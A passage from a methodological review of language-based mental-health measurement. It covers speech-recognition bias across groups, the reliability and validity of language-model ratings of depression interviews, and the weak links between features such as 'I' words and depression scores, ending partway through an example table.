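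First language can matter even more. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), the average error on read-aloud speech was 0.7% for US English speakers and 14.3% for speakers whose first language was Vietnamese. Among the Vietnamese speakers, it was 18.1% for men and 10.5% for women. Men also had higher error rates than women in every analysis in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), though only some of the differences were significant. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary of findings from clinical interviews, Just and colleagues found more errors for speakers born outside Germany, and Ciampelli and colleagues (2023) found that deletions and substitutions disproportionately affected patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders.

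Transcription errors that are more common in one group can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose two groups both use "I" for 6% of their words, but the software misses one in ten of the second group's "I"s, perhaps because they run into the next word. The second group's measured rate would be about 5.4%. That gap is roughly 0.4 of the standard deviation between people, and longer recordings would make it look more certain without removing it.

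A better way to detect a problem like this is to have people correct some transcripts from each group by hand, calculate the score from the original and corrected versions, and check whether the two scores agree equally well in every group. An overall error rate can't show differences between groups.

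## Reliability of ratings made by language models

Unlike a word count, a language model's rating of the same transcript can change if researchers switch models, reword the instruction or ask for letters instead of digits. The rater is therefore the whole configuration, including the model, instruction and response format, and how reliable its ratings look depends on which parts a study allows to vary.

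### Repeating the same request

The most common reliability check is to send the same request several times. The answers can differ because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so its answers are mostly the same.

A model's ratings can be consistent without being accurate. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025) used the open model Mixtral to rate suicide risk in 100 conversations from a crisis text line for young people. With a plain instruction and temperature 0, the ratings agreed perfectly from run to run. They agreed only moderately with the ratings of four human experts, and agreement was poor on some clinically critical items.

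Loweimi and colleagues used a more typical temperature of about 0.7. Two of their three models still had run-to-run ICCs of 0.89 to 0.96, but the ratings correlated with the questionnaire at only 0.38 to 0.56. The team also prompted each model to list the words in the transcript that had influenced its rating. Two models could rank the speakers in much the same order, with a correlation of up to 0.87, but on average only 7% to 25% of the words listed by either model appeared in both lists.

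Newer models can also change their answers between runs. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade the severity of depression in online posts. With one prompt, an identical second run changed 105 of 706 labels for one model and 132 for the other. A more structured prompt cut these numbers to 21 and 29. Overall agreement with the reference labels was nearly the same in both runs, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the changes.

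### Generalizability theory

A repeated run can't reveal what would have happened with a different model or wording. For that, researchers use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It extends the split between days and prompts described in the previous section to every choice that goes into a rating:

$$\sigma^2_{total} = \sigma^2_{person} + \sigma^2_{model} + \sigma^2_{wording} + \sigma^2_{format} + \sigma^2_{interactions}$$

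The person term is the variation from stable differences between people, averaged over all configurations. The model, wording and format terms are offsets that apply to everyone. If one model rates Anna 6 and Ben 12, and another rates them 11 and 17, the second model has an offset of 5 points relative to the first. If the second model instead rates Anna 17 and Ben 11, the two models' ratings differ on who is worse off, and that variation is part of the interaction between person and model.

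Offsets do no harm when a study uses one configuration throughout and only ranks people. They matter as soon as a clinic compares a score with a threshold. The theory therefore has two reliability coefficients. For a single configuration, they are

$$R_{ranking} = \frac{\sigma^2_{person}}{\sigma^2_{person} + \sigma^2_{person\ interactions}} \qquad R_{level} = \frac{\sigma^2_{person}}{\sigma^2_{total}}$$

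The technical names are the generalizability coefficient and the dependability coefficient. When researchers average over several models, they divide each term that involves the model by the number of models. Likewise, when they average over wordings or formats, they divide the terms that involve wording or format by the number of each.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show why repeated runs make a rating look better than it is. Three imaginary models grade 120 short texts with four wordings, five times each. The variance between texts is 1.089. Disagreements about which texts are better add 0.052 for wordings, 0.154 for models and 0.072 for particular combinations of the two. Differences between runs add 0.108. A run-to-run check holds the model and wording fixed, so it treats their disagreements as if they were real differences between texts:

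$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} \approx 0.93$$

With only 1.089 in the numerator, the reliability of a single rating is 0.74. Averaging five runs of one configuration raises it only to 0.78, while averaging four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raises it to 0.88.

### 880 configurations, 189 interviews

Lin applied this theory to real interviews about mental health. The 189 participants had filled in the PHQ-8 and then talked to an animated interviewer that a person in another room controlled. Typists transcribed the conversations. Lin chose 11 open models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, and combined them with the other choices a researcher has to make:

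- five instructions, such as filling in the questionnaire on the participant's behalf, rating as an experienced psychiatrist, or counting only symptoms that the participant explicitly reports
- the participant's words alone or the whole conversation
- eight symptom ratings added together, or one overall total
- for the symptom ratings, answers as digits from 0 to 3, as letters from A to D, or as the same letters in reverse
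- the likeliest answer or the average weighted by probability

Each of the 880 configurations rated every interview. Lin registered the plan in advance and read the probability of each permitted answer directly from the model, so random word choice did not affect the ratings.

The variance analysis covers the 330 configurations that added up symptom ratings and used the weighted average.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
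|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Particular pairings of model and answer format | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between people | 10.5% |
| Models disagreeing about particular people | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Other interactions that involve the person | 12.8% |
| Other interactions between choices | 9.2% |

Model choice accounted for nearly three times as much variation as stable differences between people. With a single configuration, reliability is 0.11 for a person's absolute score and about 0.33 for ranking people, calculated as 10.5/(10.5 + 8.1 + 12.8). Both figures are far below the usual standard for a questionnaire.

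The share of variance attributed to each factor depends on which conditions a researcher includes. Lin's grid includes very small models and reversed answer letters, which few clinics would choose. Even when all answers were digits, though, model choice accounted for 2.4 times as much variation as the person being rated. The ratio was 3.0 with one neutral wording, one format and only the participant's speech.

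Averaging helps with ranking much more than with levels. The mean over all models, wordings, formats and both versions of the transcript has a reliability of 0.85 for ranking people and 0.55 for measuring their level. Eleven models, five wordings and three formats are too few for their offsets to cancel out.

Lin then ran the fixed procedure once on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, which were conducted by an automated interviewer and transcribed automatically. Only the participants' words were available, which left 440 configurations. Stable differences between people explained 13.0% of the variance, and model choice explained 26.2%.

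### Equal AUCs, different decisions

Many of the configurations would have passed an ordinary validation study. Their AUCs for detecting a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, and 540 of the 880 reached 0.70. Two of those 540 chosen at random, each flagging everyone it rated at 10 or more, would disagree about 40% of participants, and the figure was the same in the new interviews. Two raters who each flagged a random 30% of people would disagree about 42%. Half of the 880 configurations gave a rating of 10 or more to one participant whose PHQ-8 total was 5.

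Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, the two models from the first section with nearly equal AUCs, are an extreme case of disagreement. Their typical configurations flag 24 and 80 of every 100 people, so they must disagree about at least 56.

The AUC can fail to reflect a difference between two raters' scores. In a hypothetical example with five people, rater B gives everyone exactly six points more than rater A.

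| | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 14 | 20 |
| Ben | yes | 9 | 15 |
| Carl | no | 10 | 16 |
| Dina | no | 5 | 11 |
| Eve | no | 3 | 9 |

Two cases and three non-cases make six pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the case scores higher. Rater A scores Ana above all three non-cases, and Ben above Dina and Eve but below Carl. The case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Rater B scores everyone six points higher, which doesn't change the order within any pair, so its AUC is also 0.83. But the threshold is still 10, so rater A flags Ana and Carl, while rater B flags everyone except Eve.

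In Lin's data, a configuration's average over-rating of the PHQ-8 explained 91% of the variance in the share of people it flagged (R² = 0.91). Some of this relationship is expected because both figures are calculated from the same scores. Near the middle of the curve, configurations flagged about 13 more people in 100 for each extra point of over-rating. Among configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairs with AUCs within 0.02 of each other typically differed by 28 percentage points in the share flagged.

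Other studies have also found that models rank patients well but get the level of their scores wrong. In *ADAPTS* (2026), models that re-rated clinicians' depression and anxiety interviews put the patients in roughly the right order, but their scores had persistent offsets. Adding clinical scoring conventions to the instructions reduced these offsets.

### What a small choice can do

Reversing the answer letters is the clearest test of whether an arbitrary choice affects the ratings. In the normal order, A means "not at all" and D means "nearly every day". Lin reversed the order without changing the interview or the symptoms, and the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points and by as much as 85. A likely reason is that language models tend to favour some answer letters over others. A model that favours A will rate people lower in the normal order and higher in the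 reversed order. Ratings given as letters also ranked people less well than ratings given as digits. The median AUC was 0.71 for letters in the normal order, 0.66 for reversed letters and 0.78 for digits.

Some choices of instructions change the task as well as its wording. Telling the models to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the share flagged by 27 percentage points. Telling them to act as a psychiatrist, as researchers often do, made much less difference, changing about 7% of decisions.

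Ratings also depend on the software used to run the model. When Lin reran Qwen2.5 7B from a compressed file with a different program, a median of 21% of decisions changed. Few published studies describe their software in enough detail for others to reproduce the setup, so most would not lead a reader to expect such a change.

*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 open models on 541 interviews in which trained staff had scored depression from 0 to 60. Asking a model to rate each of the ten symptoms separately, with the relevant part of the interview, and adding up the ratings was usually more accurate than asking for the total directly. This method reduced the average error of Qwen 2.5 72B from 5.5 points to 3.8, and that of QwQ from 21.1 to 4.0. Part of QwQ's improvement is an artefact of the scoring, which counted every unusable answer as a 60-point error. QwQ gave about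 35 unusable totals per run, which alone would add nearly 4 points to its average error.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for post-traumatic stress disorder. Asking the model directly for one total score generally worked better than asking for four partial scores and adding them. Kebe and colleagues' interviewers had asked about each symptom in turn, whereas these participants had answered open questions. But a clinic can't choose between the two methods by copying the one that worked better in another study.

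### How many people to flag, and whom

Two raters can disagree because one flags more people, or because they flag different people. Lin separates the two with a simple identity. If raters A and B flag shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of a group, then

$$\text{disagreement} = |p_A - p_B| + 2\min(\text{share only A flags},\ \text{share only B flags})$$

Across the 540 configurations, differences in how many people each rater flagged made 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement unavoidable. Lenient raters flagged almost everyone the strict raters flagged, and many others.

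Language models can disagree about which people to select even when differences in their scales are removed. Lin tested this by having each rater select the same number of people, equal to the number of participants who had scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. Two raters with good AUCs still made different decisions about 18% of people. If each rater chose 30 people from a group of 100 for referral, the two lists would share 21 names, and the other nine on each list (30%) would be different.

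With the fixed threshold, participants with few or no symptoms accounted for almost half of the disagreement. When the number of places was equal, the raters rarely disagreed about them and disagreed most about people with moderate or severe symptoms.

### Recalibration with 40 participants

Offsets cause most of the disagreement, so giving each configuration its own threshold could reduce it. Lin set these thresholds using the questionnaire totals of 40 randomly drawn participants. If 12 of the 40 had scored 10 or more, for example, each configuration got the threshold that flagged the number of them closest to 12. Lin then tested the thresholds on everyone else and repeated the procedure 200 times with different draws. The table compares this rule with the original threshold and two alternatives.

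| Threshold rule | Correct decisions | Two raters disagree | Cases flagged (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold of 10 | 61% | 40% | 83% |
| Match the share of cases | 75% | 20% | 56% |
| Linear regression on the questionnaire | 75% | 16% | 42% |
| Keep at least 80% of known cases | 68% | 27% | 78% |

Matching the share of cases raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement. The results were almost the same in the new interviews, where accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%. These analyses were exploratory because Lin added them after seeing the main results.

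The recalibrated raters were right 75% of the time, only slightly more often than a rule that flagged nobody, which would be right for the roughly 70% of participants who were below the questionnaire threshold. The raters also missed nearly half the cases. Linear regression had the lowest disagreement but missed the most cases.

After recalibration, two raters still made different decisions about one person in five. Disagreement fell only from 22% with 20 labelled participants to 20% with 80, so more data wouldn't solve this. Recalibration moves a rater's threshold, which changes how many people it flags but not the order in which it ranks them.

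Recalibration may also not carry over to another setting. When Lin subtracted the offsets found in the original interviews from the ratings in the new set, the median share of participants flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had scored 10 or more. Thresholds that matched the share of cases came closer, flagging 37%.

### Does internal consistency show a good instrument?

Internal consistency is a poor check of reliability for word lists, but it suits a rating made of several items better, because the model answers every item for every person.

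Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, built a scale for how engaged patients are in psychotherapy. The language model Llama 3.1 8B rated 1,131 automatically transcribed sessions from 155 patients on 120 items, each from 0 to 100. The team kept eight items and averaged them. Omega, a measure of internal consistency related to Cronbach's alpha, was 0.953.

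Omega was probably that high because of how the team built the scale. They dropped every item that correlated with the rest at 0.70 or less, then chose the eight that correlated best with the measures they were using for validation. Three of the final items are about homework and differ only slightly in wording (how consistently the patient completes it, how motivated they are to do it, and how accountable they are for it). The team chose the items in one group of patients and tested them in another, where omega was still 0.947, which rules out a lucky selection of items. The study used only one model and one wording, so it can't show how the scale would behave with others.

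Correlations with other measures are better evidence for the scale. Patients with higher scores were more motivated according to a questionnaire (0.41), put in more effort between sessions according to their therapists (0.39) and later had fewer symptoms (−0.30). These correlations are respectable, given that patients' and therapists' own ratings of their working relationship correlated at only 0.42, but they are much weaker than a reader might expect from a scale with an omega of 0.95. Scores also rose in sessions that patients felt had helped them cope with their problems, so the scale seems to pick up some change within a person.

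Lin tested whether consistency predicted accuracy across hundreds of raters. The median alpha was 0.91, well within the range that textbooks call excellent. Alpha's correlation with the AUC was 0.02 in the original interviews and −0.06 in the new ones. Alpha was somewhat useful for comparing configurations of the same model (median correlations of 0.51 and 0.34), but not for choosing between models.

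For example, a model that formed one overall impression of the man with the sleep trouble, as mildly depressed, might give him 1 on all eight items, although his only points on the questionnaire were for sleep and tiredness. If it rated everyone this way, repeating one score per person across all the items, its item scores would be perfectly correlated and its alpha would be 1, whether or not its impressions were right. A more accurate rater, who gave the man points only for sleep and tiredness, would have a lower alpha.

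Rewording the instruction was a better check. Configurations whose ratings stayed similar across the five wordings tended to have higher AUCs (a correlation of 0.71, and 0.67 in the new interviews). Agreement between repeated runs, which Lin calculated from the answer probabilities, correlated with AUC about as strongly (0.76). Both measures help identify bad configurations but don't reliably identify the best one. Choosing each model's most stable configuration beat a plain default (the questionnaire's own wording with digits) in only 5 of 11 models.

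### Agreement with trained raters

Several studies report that language models agree with trained people about as well as people agree with one another, usually with an ICC near 0.75. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on parts of interviews with 373 people, most of them at high risk of psychosis. Llama 3.3 70B had ICCs of 0.74 for the severity of symptoms and 0.75 for their frequency. The paper cites ICCs of 0.79 to 0.88 between trained people on similar interviews. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had an ICC of only 0.18 for severity despite a correlation of 0.51, which means its scores were too high or too low overall or had the wrong spread.

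The large model's mistakes were mostly false positives. It correctly classified 93% of the people who met the criteria for high risk but only 58% of those who did not. When clinicians reviewed the 15 worst disagreements, they found that about half came from treating understandable experiences, such as mistrust after being bullied, as symptoms. In two of the 15, the clinicians agreed with the model's rating.

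The ICC of 0.73 in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* overstates the reliability of a single rating, because it applies to the average of the model's rating and the human's. A clinic that used the model to save time would have only the model's rating. The correlation between the two was 0.58, which the averaging formula from the previous section converts to 2(0.58)/1.58, or 0.73. This form of the ICC also ignores offsets. Human raters in the same research programme had to meet a stricter standard. *Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* reports ICCs above 0.8 between trainees and a gold standard, for single ratings and with offsets counted as errors.

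It also matters who the human raters are. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports an average ICC of 0.74 between Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings of emotions in therapy conversations and human ratings, but the human raters were trained students rather than clinicians.

Agreement between human raters doesn't prove accuracy either. Kaliosis and colleagues had two experts read 187 interviews and estimate the severity of each person's post-traumatic stress. The experts agreed almost perfectly (ICC = 0.96), yet their estimates correlated with the participants' own questionnaire scores at only 0.44, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5's estimates. The videotape study of American and British psychiatrists shows that experts with different training can agree much less than these two did.

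Combining raters further improved agreement with the questionnaires. Across all 1,437 people, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation with the questionnaires of between 0.44 and 0.48 in most configurations. Averaging them with the ratings of a much smaller model trained on such questionnaires raised the correlation to 0.57. Combining very similar models helped little, as one would expect if they make the same mistakes.

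### Larger models, reasoning and updates

Lin's results come from models with at most 21 billion parameters, because the interviews had to stay on a local computer. The models also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Larger models that reason before they answer may do better.

There is some evidence that larger models and longer reasoning improve ratings. In Lin's study, larger models ranked people better and their configurations agreed more often. In the post-traumatic stress study, setting OpenAI's o3-mini to reason for longer raised its correlation with the questionnaires from 0.39 to 0.42 and reduced its average error from 9.6 points to 8.2. The gains for GPT-5 were smaller.

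However, the other choices still matter with larger models and reasoning models. Qwen2.5 14B, the best model in Lin's study by median AUC, ranked people well in all 80 of its configurations, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.88, but the share of people it flagged ranged from 1% to 82%. Among the models Kebe and colleagues tested, which had up to 400 billion parameters, the reasoning models gained most from adding up symptom ratings. For example, Qwen 3 235B had an average error of 7.6 points when asked for a total and 3.7 when its symptom ratings were summed. It is not yet known whether the strongest commercial models would vary as much as Lin's did across a similar set of configurations.

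No psychiatrists rated Lin's 189 transcripts, so there is no figure for clinicians to compare with the 40% disagreement. Psychiatrists who read the same transcripts without asking any questions might also disagree a good deal.

Model updates create a problem that human raters don't have in the same form. Kishore points out that companies can change a commercial model without notice, so a clinic may not learn that its rater has changed. Lin's comparison of two Llama models suggests how large the effect could be. Moving from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, with every other choice unchanged, reversed 73% of decisions, mainly because the smaller model typically flagged 97% of people and the larger one 24%. If a patient's rating falls from 14 to 8 over three months, the cause could be recovery or a change of model.

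## Agreement with clinical measures

A rating can be consistent without measuring depression. The usual check is *convergent validity*, the agreement between a score and other measures of the same condition, such as a questionnaire or a diagnostic interview.

### How much agreement to expect

Two questionnaires about low mood agree partly because people bring the same response habits to both. Someone who plays down problems on one will probably do the same on the other. Those habits don't affect a language score, so its correlation with a questionnaire will usually be lower, even if both reflect the same condition well.

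In *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (Faust, Awad and colleagues, 2026), 94 clients of an online therapy clinic in California filled in the OQ-45, a 45-item questionnaire about general distress, before their sessions. A language model rated how positive or negative the clients' words were in 751 sessions. This rating correlated with the questionnaire total at −0.31, so more positive language went with less distress. The questionnaire's three subscales (symptoms, relationships and social role) correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.63 to 0.69.

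Other pairs of methods give similar figures. In *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, models of recorded speech correlated at 0.47 with the PHQ-9 in people whose data were not used in training. The assessments of the two experts who read trauma interviews for Kaliosis and colleagues correlated at 0.44 with the participants' own questionnaires. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 for Facebook posts and 0.29 for text messages.

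A decent language score can therefore reasonably be expected to correlate at 0.3 to 0.5 with a clinical measure. A much higher correlation is encouraging only if the two measures don't share information. For instance, the language models in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* reached a correlation of 0.90 when the interviewer had asked about symptoms and 0.57 when people told their life stories.

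### "I" words

No single feature has a longer record than the use of "I". *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 correlations from 3,758 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.16). It included many unpublished results, which matters because studies that find no effect are often not published. Published and unpublished correlations did not differ reliably, and neither did those for men and women.

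Tackman and colleagues (2018), in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in two countries, following a preregistered analysis plan. The correlation between depression and first-person singular pronoun use was 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13), and it largely reflected a broader tendency towards negative emotion. The link held for "I" and "me" but not for "my". It also disappeared when people were talking or writing about impersonal matters, so pronoun use is probably of little value as a measure of depression when a clinic has patients describe a picture.

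The two syntheses agree closely enough to leave little doubt that the average correlation is real and very small. A correlation of 0.13 means that the use of "I" accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression scores (0.13² = 0.017). Of the half of a sample that says "I" most, about 54% will be in the more depressed half, compared with 50% by chance.

The same correlation can be expressed as a gap between two equally large groups, one depressed and one not. In standard deviations, the gap is

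$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.26}{0.99} \approx 0.26$$

If "I" rates follow a bell curve in both groups, the curves overlap by about 90%. A randomly chosen depressed person would have a 57% chance of saying "I" more often than a randomly chosen person without depression (an AUC of 0.57).

Some of this weakness comes from short texts. If all the pooled studies had used "I" counts as unreliable as those from the 200-word transcripts in the earlier example, the same correction would raise the correlation from 0.13 to 0.21 (0.13/0.61), still leaving more than 95% of the variation unexplained.

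In the primary care recordings, Chen and colleagues found that "I" words made up 6.92% of the speech of patients with a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more and 6.53% of other patients' speech, a difference of about four words in a thousand. The reported test statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. In a thousand-word transcript, counting error alone is about 0.8 percentage points, twice the difference between the groups.

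Individual studies will sometimes miss an effect this small or find the reverse. In *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity* (2023), a classifier that used only the "I" rate had an AUC of 0.4 for PHQ-9 status, which is worse than guessing.

### Emotion words, word count and topics

Emotion words agree somewhat better with clinical measures. In Chen and colleagues' recordings, depressed patients' visits differed most from the others in LIWC's overall emotional tone, a balance of positive and negative words. The published test statistics convert to correlations of about 0.22 for tone and 0.17 each for negative emotion and sadness. Sadness words were very rare, at 0.06% of all words in depressed patients' visits and 0.02% in the others. In a typical visit of about 2,400 words, that is an average of about 1.4 sadness words for depressed patients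 and 0.5 for the others.

These figures cover the whole conversation, including the doctor's questions about mood. The patients' own emotion words are harder to judge because the published numbers are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues report that positive words made up about 13% of patients' speech, but emotional words of all kinds made up only about 4%.

The largest collection of therapy messages shows a similar pattern. *Behavioral Activation and Depression Symptomatology* (Burkhardt, 2021) analysed what 10,718 clients of the online service Talkspace wrote to their therapists, and compared each PHQ-9 score with the messages from the two weeks the questionnaire covered. At the start of treatment, clients with more severe depression used "I" and sadness words more often, used "we" less often, and wrote in a more negative tone overall.

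In a sample that large, though, even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, so significance is almost no indication of how strong the relationship is. The paper's models explained 68% to 80% of the variance in PHQ-9 scores, but they included a separate term for each client, which can account for a client's usual level of depression whatever words the client uses. The percentages therefore don't measure how much the words explain.

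The amount clients wrote had no detectable relation to severity at the start of treatment (*P* = 0.33). The sample had more than 10,000 people, so any link must be tiny. This result applies to typed messages, which people can write whenever they like. Someone whose depression has slowed their speech might still say noticeably less in a ten-minute interview.

*The relationship between linguistic expression and symptoms of depression* (2018), a study of blogs, found a much stronger single feature, words with a present focus such as "is" and "here", which correlated with depression at 0.42. But the interval ran from 0.14 to 0.62, and the researchers had picked the strongest of many features in a small sample, which tends to exaggerate correlations.

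The main evidence on topics comes from the answers that Cortal and colleagues grouped by meaning. Among 1,338 French adults, group membership accounted for 19% of the variance in PHQ-9 totals (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44) and 14% to 16% of the variance in anxiety, insomnia and fatigue.

Links with clinical scores depended heavily on the interview question. A question about feelings and sleep produced the strongest links, unsurprisingly, since the PHQ-9 covers the same topics. Questions about past or future events produced groups that explained at most 5% of the variance in clinical scores. When people described their last 24 hours, the groups also differed in age and sex. Group membership explained 27% of the variance in age, since details such as school or retirement strongly indicate how old a speaker is.

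Associations with a diagnosis were stronger in the smaller clinical samples, at 0.74 (on a scale from 0 to 1) among 116 Italian speakers and 0.55 among 52 Chinese speakers. An association with suicide risk among 90 Spanish speakers was too unstable to rely on. Tieleman and colleagues cite a study of therapy sessions with 124 patients, in which a topic model's estimates had a correlation of 0.45 with symptom severity.

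Scoring whole utterances instead of single words should help measure emotion. For the sentiment ratings from the California clinic, software labelled each utterance on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, then averaged the labels over the client's speaking time. As one would hope, sentiment correlated more strongly with the symptom subscale (−0.34) than with the relationship and social-role subscales (both about −0.20).

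The clinic's data also provide a check on whether the score reflects only gloomy subject matter. Therapists' sentiment correlated with their clients' (0.50), presumably because both were discussing the same things. But the therapists' sentiment was almost uncorrelated with the clients' distress (−0.02). So the clients' score seems to reflect how they talk as well as the topic.

Individual labels were often odd. In Faust and colleagues' sample transcript, the software marked as negative a client's remark that recent sessions had been eye-opening and another about feeling less overwhelmed. Averaging the labels over 50 minutes removes much of this noise, but it would not correct a consistent tendency to misread talk of recovery as distress.

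### Pooled results for whole models

Combining features should improve on any one of them. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, reviewed 123 publications on detecting depression from people's own speech or writing. They left out social media studies, because many of those define depression by the same posts that the model then reads. The pooled results were:

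| Statistic | Studies | Pooled value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43 | 0.80 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | 16 | 0.71 | 0.63–0.78 |
| AUC | 14 | 0.79 | 0.70–0.85 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are correct. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so cases and non-cases count equally however many there are of each. If $\pi$ is the share of people who are depressed, then

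$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

Most samples contain more people without depression than with it, so a model can raise its accuracy by classifying more people as not depressed. Suppose 20% of a sample are depressed, and a model flags 55% of them and leaves 87% of the rest unflagged. Its accuracy is 0.2(0.55) + 0.8(0.87), or 81%, and its balanced accuracy is 71%. Both are very close to the pooled figures. A model that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 80% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

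In one study from the review, De Hond and colleagues (2024) tried to detect depression in emails that 4,070 cancer patients had sent to their care teams. Only 127 of the patients had a recorded diagnosis, so a model that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate. The study's model was 92.5% accurate, but it found just 13% of the cases and had an AUC of 0.54.

Imbalance may not explain the entire gap between 0.80 and 0.71, because the two averages come from different sets of studies. The balanced figure is the better guide to what these models can do, even though it comes from fewer studies.

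Both figures are probably somewhat too high, since Fisher and colleagues took the best-performing model from each study. Results also varied widely. When the researchers tested each characteristic on its own, only the source of the text reliably explained any of this variation, and it explained about 14%. Pooled accuracy was 84% for clinical interviews, 75% for answers to open questions and 70% for conversations with therapists, though the last figure comes from two studies. Classifiers built on modern language models averaged 81%, the same as traditional ones such as logistic regression.

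A separate synthesis reports its results as a correlation. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, pooled 15 models from 11 studies and got *r* = 0.605. It would be natural to read this as the correlation between predicted and actual questionnaire totals, but they calculated it from each model's sensitivity and specificity. The standard conversion has three steps:

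$$OR = \frac{\text{sens}}{1-\text{sens}} \times \frac{\text{spec}}{1-\text{spec}}, \qquad d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\ln OR, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}$$

The weakest of the 15 models had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 86%. This gives an odds ratio of 3.0, which converts to *d* = 0.61 and *r* = 0.29. An *r* of 0.605 corresponds, by the same formulas, to a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each. The 0.605 figure therefore describes yes-or-no decisions, and it can't be compared directly with a correlation between two sets of scores.

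The average also combines very different results. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true value in a new study could lie between 0.14 and 0.85. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, each would be between 56%, barely better than chance, and 95%. The median sample had 110 people, and small samples can make a model look more accurate than it is. The review may also have raised the average by keeping only the best model for each set of texts and dropping older papers with few citations.

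Models that predicted a clinician's diagnosis did better than models that predicted a questionnaire result (0.69 compared with 0.50). Clinicians' diagnoses may be the better criterion, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But in six of the eight models that predicted diagnoses, about half the participants were depressed, far more than in an ordinary clinic. Researchers who recruit diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers leave out many people in between, who are the hardest to classify.

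### Four methods on the same visits

Pooled figures can't show which method is best, because each study has its own patients, questions and criterion. Chen and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem by testing four methods on the same 1,108 primary care visits with the same PHQ-9 threshold. These are the AUCs:

| Method | Whole conversation | Patient's words only | Doctor's and staff's words only |
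|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model (GPT-OSS) | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.743 |
| LIWC percentages | 0.742 | 0.557 | 0.534 |
| Embeddings | 0.740 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| Fine-tuned language model (ModernBERT) | 0.664 | not tested | not tested |

On whole conversations, the top three are too close to rank with much confidence. The AUCs of the fitted models typically varied by 0.04 or 0.05 from one part of the data to another. Balanced accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.70 for all three, almost exactly the pooled estimate from Fisher and colleagues. Fine-tuning did worst, and the team suggests this may be because brief remarks about mood get lost in a long conversation about other things.

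About 40% to 45% of the patients flagged by the top three methods scored 10 or more, close to the 42% that the team quotes for doctors' unaided diagnoses. The methods found 68% to 74% of the cases, while doctors found about half. The team's choice of thresholds, described earlier, slightly favours the software.

Removing the doctor's words lowered the embeddings' score by 0.02 but, surprisingly, lowered LIWC's by nearly 0.19, to barely above chance. The team's explanation is that LIWC depends on the combined signal from both speakers. For example, doctors said "I" slightly more in visits with depressed patients.

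The published averages suggest that something else may be involved. Patients spoke about 45% of the words, so the "I" rate of a whole conversation should be roughly 6.3% in visits with depressed patients and 6.0% in the others. Chen and colleagues report 6.3% and 5.6%. Patients without depression may have spoken a smaller share of the words, but that share would have to be implausibly small to explain the whole difference. The combined transcripts may also have differed from the separate ones. Until someone checks, LIWC's 0.742 is less certain than the other figures.

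Transcript length mattered less than one might expect. GPT-OSS reached an AUC of 0.675 and the embeddings 0.603 from the first 128 tokens of a patient's speech (perhaps 100 words), evidently because some patients mention what is wrong almost immediately.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

Nearly all of this evidence concerns differences between people. The invented figures below, for three patients before and after treatment, show how a score can rank people well without tracking their recovery.

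| | PHQ-9 before | PHQ-9 after | Language score before | Language score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 20 | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| Gus | 14 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Hal | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

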